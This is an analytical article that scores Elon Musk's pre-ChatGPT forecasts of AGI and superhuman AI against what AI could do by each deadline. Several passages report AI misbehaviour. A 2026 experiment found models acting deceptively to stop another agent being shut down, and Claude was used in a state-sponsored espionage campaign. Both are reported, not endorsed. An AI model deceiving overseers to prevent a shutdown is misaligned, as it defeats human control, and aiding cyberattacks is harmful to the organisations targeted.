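# Elon Musk's forecasts of AGI and superhuman AI before ChatGPT, 2014–2022

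## What Musk said about AI timing, and how the statements can be scored

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has warned in public about artificial intelligence (AI) since 2014. He put no date on most of his early warnings, but a few times he said AI would become dangerous, match human beings or far surpass them by a given year or within a given number of years. He made at least five such forecasts between November 2014 and May 2022, before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Some of the deadlines have passed, and the latest is 2040. Comparing the forecasts with events takes some care, because Musk was forecasting several different things and had his own interests in the industry.

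### Musk's positions and interests

Musk came to AI as an investor, putting money into Vicarious, an AI company, and DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google later bought. He told CNBC in 2014 that he was not after profit and wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on" in the field, as Lucinda Shen of Fortune recalled in 2017. Emerj, a website that catalogued his remarks on AI up to April 2017, dates the interview to 17 June 2014. Five months later, in a comment preserved in the forum post *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, he cited DeepMind as a reason to believe him, claiming inside knowledge that his readers could not check. He wrote that people without direct exposure to such groups had "no idea" how fast the field was moving.

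In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the message. By the end of the year, the two had helped set up OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory, with Musk as co-chair.

In that post he received research reports that outsiders did not see. OpenAI (2024) selected several to publish in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* while it was fighting him in court. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and leading AI researcher, told Musk that within three years AI should consistently win programming competitions and settle a long-standing unproven theorem. Sutskever thought that in as little as four years computers would be powerful enough for an overnight experiment to produce human-level AI, given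 the right algorithm, and that finding the algorithm would take another two to four years. Those figures add up to roughly 2023 to 2025. Five weeks earlier, Musk had tweeted a much later range, 2030 to 2040, though for a more demanding milestone.

OpenAI says that Musk also asked, in the autumn of 2017, for a majority of the shares in a planned for-profit company, initial control of it and the post of chief executive. His co-founders refused. He proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla instead, told them in January 2018 that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and resigned as co-chair in February. In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, at "0%. Not 1%". Musk's figures about the AI race were therefore also arguments about who should fund OpenAI and how it should be run, which is a reason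 to be cautious about the private estimate he had sent its founders in 2016. He had less to gain from OpenAI's success after 2018, since the company says he repeatedly declined equity in its for-profit arm.

Musk led Tesla throughout these years, and the company needed AI for its self-driving cars. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Elon Musk*, he said that an autonomous car was "arguably worth five to 10 times more" than one without autonomy. In early February 2018 he forwarded to OpenAI's founders an email suggesting that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", and called the idea "exactly right", as OpenAI disclosed in an earlier post. He also recruited for AI work while warning about AI. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) reports that at a dinner at Zuckerberg's house in November 2014, Musk insisted to Facebook's researchers that AI was dangerous,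 and that a few weeks later he phoned one of them, Yann LeCun, to ask who might work on Tesla's self-driving project. By 2020 Musk was citing his work with AI at Tesla as the reason for his confidence about timing.

In 2017 he also launched Neuralink, a company that aims to connect brains to computers. He described its aspiration as "to avoid AI becoming other".

Predictions that advanced AI would arrive soon suited most of these ventures. Tesla gained if investors believed that AI was moving fast, OpenAI's fundraising depended on urgency, and Neuralink's stated purpose made little sense unless very capable machines were on the way. These interests don't make his forecasts wrong, and his calls for regulation are hard to explain by self-interest alone, since he was asking for public oversight of a technology that his own companies were developing. An Emerj article raised the possibility that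 Musk wanted rules that would hold back Google and Facebook, but called it "somewhat unlikely".

### What the forecasts were about

Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as playing Go or steering a car. *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat* (Morris, 2018) reproduces a February 2018 tweet in which Musk distinguished narrow AI from general AI. He gave a car as his example of narrow AI and said general AI has vastly more computing power and "an open-ended utility function", meaning goals that do not tie it to a single job. His example is slightly at odds with his later reliance on what he had seen at Tesla.

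Three terms for more general systems matter here, and they set different bars:

- **Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** has roughly the range and flexibility of human intelligence. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, use nearly the same definition. Musk supplied no test for it in his dated forecasts.
- **High-level machine intelligence (HLMI)** is a milestone from surveys of AI researchers. It arrives when unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
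- **Superintelligence** is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Musk kept his gravest warnings for this. "Narrow AI is not a species-level risk," he told the South by Southwest (SXSW) festival in March 2018, in a passage that Syrmopoulos, in *Elon Musk Warns 'AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes'*, quotes; superintelligence was.

Press reports preserve the wording of the later forecasts. Musk's 2017 tweet answered a New Scientist headline about a survey of AI researchers, as Futurism's *Elon Musk Thinks AI Will Beat Humans at Everything by 2030* explains. Chirinos (2022) quotes the tweet in *Elon Musk's wildest predictions about the future*. The 2020 forecast comes from a New York Times interview that also ran as *Elon Musk* in The Irish Times; Swarajya's *Artificial Intelligence Will Be Vastly Smarter Than Humans Within Five Years* (2020) dates it to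 the weekend before 28 July. The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) quotes the tweet about 2029. The table also includes a looser remark that Musk made on stage at Stanford University in October 2015.

| Date | Setting | Musk's words | What he forecast | Implied deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Short-lived comment on the website Edge.org | "in the five year timeframe. 10 years at most" | The risk of "something seriously dangerous" from AI that is not narrow | November 2024 |
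| October 2015 | Stanford conversation | "incredibly sophisticated in 20 years" | Very advanced AI, with no threshold | October 2035 |
| February 2016 | Private email to OpenAI's founders | "Maybe it doesn't get past 50% in 2 to 3 years" | Odds, likely above 10%, of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" | February 2019 |
| June 2017 | Tweet in reply to New Scientist | "Probably closer to 2030 to 2040 imo" | HLMI | End of 2040 |
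| July 2020 | New York Times interview | "less than five years from now" | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | July 2025 |
| May 2022 | Tweet to Jack Dorsey, co-founder of Twitter | "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then" | AGI by 2029 | End of 2029 |

Musk's deadlines vary, and much of the variation arises because he was forecasting different events. Something seriously dangerous could happen well before a machine matches a person, so his 2014 forecast of danger within ten years is consistent with his 2017 forecast of HLMI in thirteen to twenty-three years. AGI by 2029 and HLMI in the 2030s are also compatible, because a machine as flexible as a person might still cost more than a worker or do some jobs worse.

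The 2020 forecast is harder to reconcile with the one that followed it. In 2020 Musk forecast AI vastly smarter than humans by mid-2025, which would presumably include AGI. In May 2022 he said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. That statement allows for an earlier arrival, but he would have had little reason to choose 2029 if he still expected AGI by mid-2025. It is more likely that he had come to expect it later.

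In the Stanford interview, the investor Steve Jurvetson, not Musk, chose 2035 as the horizon. According to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Elon Musk's Vision for the Future* (2015), Musk answered that AI would be "incredibly sophisticated" and "beyond anything the public appreciates today". In Emerj's summary, he treats a potentially far greater intelligence as a possibility two decades away, but his answer about 2035 in the transcript contains no such claim.

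He did propose a test in that conversation for whether AI is accelerating. If the date you predict for an event comes closer each year, he suggested, the field is speeding up. His example was the self-driving car, which he had thought ten years away in 2012, five years away in 2013 and at most three years away in 2015. The test requires repeated forecasts of the same event, so it cannot be applied to the forecasts in the table. It also depends on the forecaster being right. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used the same example against Musk, pointing out that he had called truly self-driving cars two years away in 2015 and had said much the same every year since.

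### Warnings without a date

Musk's best-known lines about AI concern how dangerous it could be, not when it will arrive. In August 2014 he recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he said that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon". In *Elon Musk Fears A.I. He Isn't the Only Genius to Worry*, Leaf (2017) quotes this remark alongside Musk's description of AI as perhaps humanity's "biggest existential threat". These remarks cannot be scored as forecasts of timing because there is no year by which they would turn out false.

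In 2017, Musk showed Neuralink's staff a documentary about AI and told them that there was "maybe" a "five to 10 percent chance of success" in making AI safe, according to The Independent's *AI is highly likely to destroy humans, Elon Musk warns*. He gave a probability for the outcome but no deadline, and he didn't say what would count as safe. The percentages are easy to confuse with the "five" and "10" in his 2014 comment, which were years.

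Musk gave more warnings of this kind in 2018. *Our Last Innovation?* (Preliasco, 2018), the festival's own account of his SXSW talk, quotes him on an "exponential" rate of improvement but gives no year for superintelligence. CIO Dive took a date from the talk, the end of 2019, but it concerned the safety of self-driving cars. In the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* he said that "we are rapidly headed toward digital superintelligence". *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* quotes that line and others, none of which gives a date. Axios' *Elon Musk*, on his interview for "Axios on HBO", includes a period, "on the order of a decade", but he was talking about Neuralink's brain implant.

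Metz describes a debate in March 2018 in which the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks told the writer Sam Harris, who shared Musk's concern, "This is something you have made up", implying that nobody could prove the argument right or wrong. That objection is fair when an undated warning is treated as a prediction, but it is much weaker against a forecast with a deadline. People can still have good reason to prepare for a danger whose date they do not know.

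### How to score a dated forecast

Scoring a forecast starts with stating the event as Musk described it, without making it stronger. Chirinos, writing in March 2022, reported Musk's 2014 warning that something dangerous would happen within five to ten years and correctly counted two years left, but then supported the warning with talk of an AI takeover. Musk's wording also covers dangerous events that fall well short of a takeover.

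Each forecast then gets an implied deadline, the last date on which it could come true, counted from the day Musk made it. The deadline is the far end of the range if he gave one, which gives him the benefit of the doubt, and 31 December if he named a calendar year. This rule is also generous when HLMI arrives early. For example, HLMI in 2028 would meet the deadline of the 2017 forecast, even though Musk's range would have been too late.

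The evidence is what AI systems could do, or had done, by the forecast's deadline. Progress after the deadline doesn't count. For deadlines still ahead, the state of AI in December 2026 shows how much progress is still needed, but it can't settle whether the forecast is right. The hardest evidence to weigh is uneven ability, where an AI system beats experts at some tasks but fails at others that people find easy. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the best Go player of the previous decade, but that was a success for narrow AI. The distinction is less clear for more general systems, and words such as "smarter" don't specify how many failures a machine may have and still qualify.

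Four verdicts are possible:

- **Missed:** the deadline passed without the event.
- **Held:** the event came in time.
- **Open:** the deadline lies ahead.
- **Too vague:** the wording allows no verdict.

The 2016 email fits this scheme least well, because Musk gave odds. If he put the chance of an event somewhere between 10% and 50% and it did not happen, he was not necessarily wrong, since by his own figures that was the more likely result. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether odds were sensible, so any judgement of the email has to consider what he knew when he wrote it. "Probably" in 2017 and "I'd be surprised" in 2022 also leave some room for error, but they state what he expected, which can be checked against what happened.

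## The 2014 warning of serious danger within ten years, and the 2016 estimate for DeepMind

Musk's earliest dated forecast became public by accident. In November 2014 Edge.org, a website that publishes long conversations with scientists and writers, ran "The Myth of AI" by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. According to Gizmodo's *The Myth of AI Is More Harmful Than AI Itself*, Lanier argued that the biggest threat from AI was that it was an elaborate fraud that brought religious thinking into a technical field. MIRI (2014), a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, said the conversation was partly a response to much-repeated comments by Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. A reply under Musk's name appeared below the conversation and soon disappeared.

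### A private email, in two versions

Some readers doubted that Musk had written it. In the forum discussion *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, one commenter guessed that a crank had emailed Edge in his name, partly because "10 years at most" sounded too overconfident for him. Musk's representatives then confirmed to the technology site Re/code that the words were his. According to Bednar in redOrbit, they said that Musk had emailed his views to Edge's founder, John Brockman, without intending them for publication, and that he planned a longer blog post on the subject. He does not appear to have published one, so the forecast rests on the few sentences he sent Brockman.

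Surviving copies of those sentences differ. IBTimes' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* quotes Musk on progress in "artificial intelligence (I'm not referring to narrow AI)". SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* has "artificial general intelligence" there, and also includes his statement that he is "normally super pro technology" and had not raised the issue until recent months. Both sites credit the same Reddit user for the text. Either someone altered it when copying, or the comment changed while it was online. The wording affects how the forecast is scored, because a system can be too broad to count as narrow AI and still fall well short of AGI.

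### What Musk put a date on

In both versions, Musk placed "the risk of something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. Read literally, this forecasts when there would be a risk, not when something dangerous would happen. The risk could have been real even if nothing went wrong in those ten years. On that reading, almost nothing could have proved him wrong, and the forecast is too vague to score.

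Musk went on to write that the leading AI companies recognised the danger but believed they could control "digital superintelligences" and stop bad ones from "escaping into the Internet". So he seems to have meant general AI that its makers could not contain, although "something seriously dangerous" also covers lesser events.

Forum readers were already arguing about this in 2014. The person who posted the comment noted that a disaster could be much worse than the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes amid automated trading, and still fall far short of the end of the world. Another commenter would have called the forecast correct if narrow AI helped black-market chemists invent drugs faster than regulators could respond, or if bots eliminated a tenth of jobs and caused mass unrest. Someone else objected that these were ordinary technological problems,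 like the deaths that followed the invention of the car, and that normal policy-making could handle them. A commenter with a technical background in AI thought the remaining hurdles would take far longer than five or ten years to clear.

These disagreements come down to two readings that can be checked, a strict one that requires serious harm from general AI and a loose one that accepts serious harm from any AI.

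### November 2019 and November 2024

On the strict reading, the five-year deadline passed in November 2019 without the predicted event. No general AI existed then. The most worrying language model of the time was probably GPT-2, a text generator whose full version OpenAI had withheld in February for fear of misuse. OpenAI released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

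The loose reading gives the opposite result. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. However, Musk had excluded narrow AI, and in the tweet that Morris reproduces, he gave a car as an example of it. The loose reading also makes the forecast too easy to fulfil. If software failures on the scale of the flash crash count, "something seriously dangerous" had happened four years before Musk wrote, and he was predicting more such failures.

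November 2024 is harder to judge. By then hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots that could write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. These systems were plainly not narrow, but they lacked a person's range and flexibility, so they fit the IBTimes wording of the comment but probably not the SlashGear wording.

The International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in January 2025, two months after the deadline. It lists scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material and privacy violations among the established harms of general-purpose AI. It also notes that one company had raised its rating of its model's biological-weapons risk from low to medium. It records broad agreement that existing systems were not capable enough to pose a risk of loss of control, which is the risk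 closest to what Musk described.

Incident counts suggest that harm from AI is growing, but they can't establish whether Musk's 2014 warning was correct. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* lists 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than in 2023, based on the public AI Incident Database. The database covers both narrow and general systems, doesn't require incidents to be severe, and depends on what people report, so part of the rise may come from closer attention.

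The harms on Bengio's list were serious for the people they hurt, but they came from people misusing AI tools, and nothing in Musk's comment suggests that he was worried about fraud. The strict reading fits the rest of what he wrote, and on that reading the forecast missed both deadlines. The best defence of the forecast is that Musk wrote of a "risk", and at least one developer did think its models were becoming more dangerous within the ten years.

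Forum readers discussed the 2014 prediction again after Musk's 2022 tweet about AGI by 2029. One wrote, "The prediction was wrong, happily!" Another replied that the ten-year part was "still open, to be fair", which was correct at the time. Neither said what would have counted as the predicted event, so the disagreement of 2014 was never resolved.

### After the deadline

Two later reports come closer to Musk's description. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. This was serious harm from a general-purpose system, but human spies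 directed it, and it came a year after the end of Musk's ten-year window.

The other report concerned a working paper that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz released in March 2026. They gave seven AI models a task that would lead to another AI agent being shut down, and every model acted deceptively to keep that agent running, according to Fortune (2026). The result bears on Musk's doubt in 2014 that companies could control a superintelligence, though deception in an experiment is far from one escaping human control. At the time, a forum commenter wrote that nothing from DeepMind would "escape onto the internet" any time soon.

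Both came too late to make Musk's forecast correct, but they suggest that he was more wrong about the date than about the type of danger.

### Whether an early warning was useful

A warning can be useful even if its date is wrong, provided that people use the time to prepare. Musk acted on his own warning in 2015, when he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Massachusetts non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, and helped found OpenAI. Metz describes OpenAI's goal as creating superintelligence with safeguards. A forum commenter also pointed out in 2014 that Musk reached people who did not normally read about AI risk.

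But the largest of these actions, founding OpenAI, may have made the danger worse. *OpenAI email archives* includes a January 2016 exchange in which a correspondent, whose name is redacted, told Musk that giving AI technology away would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk. Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup". Ten years later, Musk said in an interview with the editor-in-chief of The Economist that founding OpenAI, and the later split that produced Anthropic, had unintentionally accelerated the race he had hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

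He has also wondered publicly whether the warnings did harm. In May 2026, Anthropic linked misbehaviour by its models in tests to internet texts about AI. Fortune reports that Musk then joked on social media that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for his warnings about superintelligence, was to blame, and added "Maybe me too". The joke is weak evidence that Musk's own remarks contributed to the misbehaviour.

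The short deadline had a clearer drawback. Business Insider ran Musk's comment under a headline announcing killer robots within five years, which presented a risk as a certainty and dropped the ten-year limit. After 2022, a forum commenter cited the failed forecast as a reason to find his AGI date less compelling. An undated warning would have justified the same donation and laboratory without giving sceptics a deadline to hold against him. It might also have moved fewer people, including Musk himself, to act in 2015.

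### What he wrote in private

OpenAI's founding emails show whether Musk took the danger as seriously in private. Many became public through his lawsuit against Altman and the company. The U.S. District Court's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required lawyers to publish admitted exhibits every day of the trial. The court dismissed the suit in May 2026 after a jury found that Musk had sued too late.

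In November 2015, while planning the laboratory with Altman, Musk offered it as much of his time as would be useful, even at the expense of SpaceX and Tesla. He wrote that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, "then action should follow belief". He had wanted to stay in the background but concluded that he could not be "lukewarm about this". The email is Exhibit 12 in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

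Musk's side submitted the November 2015 emails, according to Business Insider (via Digital Today), so the selection suited his case. They are still good evidence that he was sincere, since he wrote them more than eight years before he sued. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* is scathing about Musk in general and calls his fears about AGI "sometimes histrionic", but concludes that he seemed committed at the time.

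That same month, Musk told OpenAI's founders to announce a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever other donors did not, but he eventually gave only about $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

The emails also show that Musk's worry was more specific than the Edge comment suggests. He feared that DeepMind would reach AGI first and that one company would control it. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote on 22 February 2016, in an email urging OpenAI to pay more for talent. He had given numerical estimates of this risk three days earlier.

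### The odds on DeepMind

Musk sent the email of 19 February 2016 to Sutskever and copied Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. He said he was surprised that researchers were taking so long to work out "concepts", which didn't sound "super hard" to him. He thought that linking a large number of neural networks was probably a key part of the answer. He also said that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" was rising every year. "Maybe it doesn't get past 50% in 2 to 3 years," he wrote, "but it likely moves past 10%."

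Sutskever replied to Musk the same morning that solving concepts would not by itself produce AI, according to the emails OpenAI published. He said researchers also had to solve unsupervised learning (learning without labelled examples), transfer learning (using knowledge from one task in another) and learning over a lifetime, and were "doing pretty badly with language right now". He added that the field lacked key ideas and that computers might also be too slow. He gave no probability, but someone who saw so many unsolved problems would be unlikely to expect them all to be solved within three years.

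Musk never defined "a deep mind". Sutskever took the subject to be "full human level AI", which is the natural reading. DeepMind had not built that by February 2019. Its successes in those three years included AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi. Both programs were narrow AI.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, can measure how much this counts against Musk. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% for an event that fails to happen scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01.

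| Forecast | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Musk gave a range of 10% to 50%, so his score lies between 0.01, which is close to perfect, and 0.25, which is what anyone would get by always answering 50%.

The outcome is also only weak evidence for much lower odds over Musk's. A more sceptical forecaster who put DeepMind's chance at 1% would have given a 99% probability to what actually happened, while someone at 10% would have given it 90%. The outcome therefore favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1 (0.99 divided by 0.90). A reader who began with no preference between the two should now lean towards the sceptic by about 52 to 48. About 24 independent failures of the same kind would be needed to favour the sceptic by ten to one. Even against someone who forecast 50%, the outcome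 favours the sceptic by a factor of only about 2.

The percentages are also ambiguous. Musk may have meant the chance that DeepMind would succeed by early 2019, which would give the email a deadline. Or he may have meant that by 2019 a well-informed person would put DeepMind's chance of eventually succeeding above 10%, in which case we can't judge the estimate by DeepMind's failure to succeed by then.

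Musk's estimate was probably too high, but not absurd. DeepMind's failure to build human-level AI by 2019 is only slight evidence against it, and what Musk knew at the time is a better basis for judging it. Sutskever's list suggests that 10% within three years was high. Musk also added that "it is far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", which is a sensible rule for running a company but pushes forecasts upwards. He was also using the figure to argue for urgency in hiring.

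### "0%. Not 1%"

Musk left no such room for error in December 2018, when he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%". A forecast of 0% rules an event out, and if the event happens, the forecast gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. A 1% forecast allows for the event but scores only slightly better, at 0.98.

OpenAI did become relevant. By May 2026 it was worth $852 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). One reader of the published emails concluded that Musk had "dramatically underestimated" its ability to compete with Google, and another thought he had relied too much on comparing how many papers each laboratory published.

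That criticism overlooks that Musk's zero applied only "without a dramatic change in execution and resources", and OpenAI's resources did change dramatically. As a non-profit, it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, by OpenAI's account. In March 2019 it created a for-profit arm, and that July Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment, the first of several. When Musk complained in 2020 that Microsoft had in effect captured the company, Altman told him that the deal had been the best way to secure billions. OpenAI's success cannot show that the zero was wrong, because nobody knows how the company would have done on donations alone.

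In the same email, Musk also wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He was right that it needed far more money, but he overstated how much and how soon. Microsoft's first billion was well short of billions per year, yet in 2020 OpenAI had GPT-3, a language model valuable enough for Microsoft to license exclusively.

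In September 2025 Musk made a similar but unconditional judgement about another rival, saying that Anthropic had no chance of winning the AI race. Within a year he called the company the leader in AI and admitted that he had been "clearly wrong", as the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* reports.

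## The 2020 forecast of AI vastly smarter than humans in under five years

In an hour-long telephone interview in July 2020, Musk told the New York Times columnist Maureen Dowd that "we're headed toward a situation where AI is vastly smarter than humans" and that he thought this was less than five years away. This was the boldest of his dated forecasts before ChatGPT, but it takes up only a few sentences of an interview mostly about his family and his companies. Its deadline is unusually precise because the interview can be dated to the day. In the version that The Irish Times reprinted, Musk breaks off to join an earnings call, where he announces a new factory in Austin. Rev's *Tesla (TSLA) Q2 2020 Earnings Call Transcript* (2020) dates that call to 22 July, which puts the deadline at 22 July 2025.

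Musk added that this "doesn't mean that everything goes to hell in five years", only that "things get unstable or weird". His forecast of the effects on the world was therefore much milder than his forecast of what machines would be able to do.

The press coverage changed both. Cuthbertson (2020), in *Elon Musk claims AI will overtake humans 'in less than five years'*, wrote in The Independent that AI could overtake humans by 2025. "Overtake" is weaker than "vastly smarter", since a machine only slightly ahead of people would have overtaken them. But the article also tied the forecast to the "singularity", a supposed point at which machine intelligence passes ours and rapidly advances beyond our comprehension, and its subheading described an existential threat as much closer than people had thought. Musk did not mention a singularity in the published interview, and he had just played down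 the danger. Cuthbertson did quote his qualification in full further down the article.

### Why Musk was so confident

Musk told Dowd that his confidence came from working with AI at Tesla. He attributed others' disagreement to hubris, saying that very smart people don't believe a machine could ever match them. He repeated the charge on the earnings call, telling investors that such people were "just way dumber than they think they are".

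Some experts may well have been too proud to take the possibility seriously, but their pride doesn't help determine whether AI will surpass humans in five years or fifty. The criticism applies only to people who think machines will never match them. Someone can fully expect computers to surpass humans and still think five years is far too short.

Musk made his remark about hubris to investors while answering a question about self-driving cars. According to Rev, he said Tesla's software was moving from analysing separate pictures to analysing video from all around the car, and that he could almost get from home to work without intervening. He also said he was "very confident" the functions of full self-driving would be complete by the end of the year. Tesla gave a test version to a small group of drivers that October, but they had to supervise it constantly.

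A self-driving car is narrow AI, so even complete success would have been weak evidence about machines that outthink people in general. Musk's answer also contained a good reason for caution. He said that once the car could handle junctions and traffic lights, there would be a long "March of Nines", in which each further gain in reliability, such as from 99% to 99.9%, would take a massive amount of work. If it takes that much work to make a machine reliable at one skill, making one reliable at nearly everything should take even longer.

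### What AI could do in the summer of 2020

Musk could have cited GPT-3 as better evidence. OpenAI had described the model in May and opened it to selected users in June, and it was widely discussed in Silicon Valley. He mentioned it to Dowd only to say that it had alarmed his partner, the singer Grimes, and that he had told her, "Welcome to me circa 10 years ago."

GPT-3 was more general than any system in a Tesla. It could translate, answer questions and imitate writing styles after seeing a few examples, without separate training for each task. OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that people guessing whether a person or GPT-3 had written a short news article were right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. In the paper's tests, the model answered every two-digit addition problem correctly, but only about a quarter of the four-digit ones. In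 longer passages it lost coherence and contradicted itself.

In July 2020, the most impressive general AI system could write fluent prose but could not reliably add up a list of prices. Musk predicted that AI would advance from that level to being vastly smarter than humans in under five years.

### Musk on Grok 4, thirteen days before the deadline

On 9 July 2025 Musk launched Grok 4, the latest model from xAI, the AI company he had founded in 2023. According to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), he first called it smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines at once, a few minutes later said it was at PhD level in everything, and a minute after that said it was better than PhD level.

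Musk then described Grok's limits, saying that the claim about PhDs applied to "academic questions" (PinkNews, *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy*, 2025). He said that Grok at times "may lack common sense" and had not yet invented new technologies or discovered new physics, though he thought that was "just a matter of time". According to a rough automatic transcript of the launch in Elon Musk Thinking's *Elon Musk's Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), he added that Grok was "partially blind", because it handled images badly, and that its tools were primitive compared with the simulation software that engineers use at Tesla and SpaceX.

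Musk was selling a product that day, including a $300-a-month version, so his admissions deserve more weight than his boasts. Even his boasts fell short of the forecast of AI vastly smarter than humans, since he was comparing Grok with students and specialists on exam questions.

In one remark that might seem to go further, Musk said it was somewhat unnerving to have an intelligence far superior to our own (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). In the transcript, though, the remark follows a passage about a future economy thousands of times larger than today's. Elsewhere in the launch, with thirteen days left in the forecast's five years, Musk still placed superhuman AI in the future, comparing AI to a "super genius child that ultimately will outsmart you".

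### Mathematics, programming and long tasks

The AI result that best supported Musk's forecast came in the forecast's last week. The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, who write full proofs for six hard problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six within those time limits, working in ordinary language. Each scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. The contest's graders marked DeepMind's proofs, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's. DeepMind had reached silver level a year earlier, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computers took up to three days to solve some of them.

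These results were remarkable, given that the field's best language model had struggled with four-digit sums five years before. But the models did not surpass the best human contestants, since both failed on the sixth problem and five teenagers got full marks.

Results in programming were less favourable to AI. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers to do 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

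The sample was small, and the margin of error ran from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers also knew their projects very well, which is when outside help is worth least. So the trial doesn't establish that AI slowed programmers in general, but it does count against the idea that they had a vastly superior mind at their disposal. The gap between what they believed and what happened is also a reason for caution about judging AI by how impressive it feels.

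METR's later results suggest the opposite. In August 2025 it began a second trial, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, and the newcomers about 4% faster, though both margins of error included no effect (METR, 2026). METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

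By late 2026 METR was comparing AI models with one another. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using the newer of two Anthropic models needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older one achieved in eight. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. These results came too late to bear on the forecast, but they show that the 19% slowdown is not a reliable description of AI today.

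METR's other measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that an AI system should complete half the time. METR determines a task's length by paying skilled professionals to do it and timing them. Most of the tasks are in software. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of nearly two hours, according to the blog emptysqua.re. GPT-5, which came out two weeks after Musk's deadline, reached about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

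Those hours measure how long a task takes a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. On tasks that take such a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. AI still failed about half the time on software tasks that take a person an afternoon, even though software was one of its best subjects.

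### Scores against an educated adult

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, published *A Definition of AGI* with a large group of co-authors, including Bengio and Marcus. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They measure it by scoring ten broad abilities, drawn from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, each worth up to 10 points.

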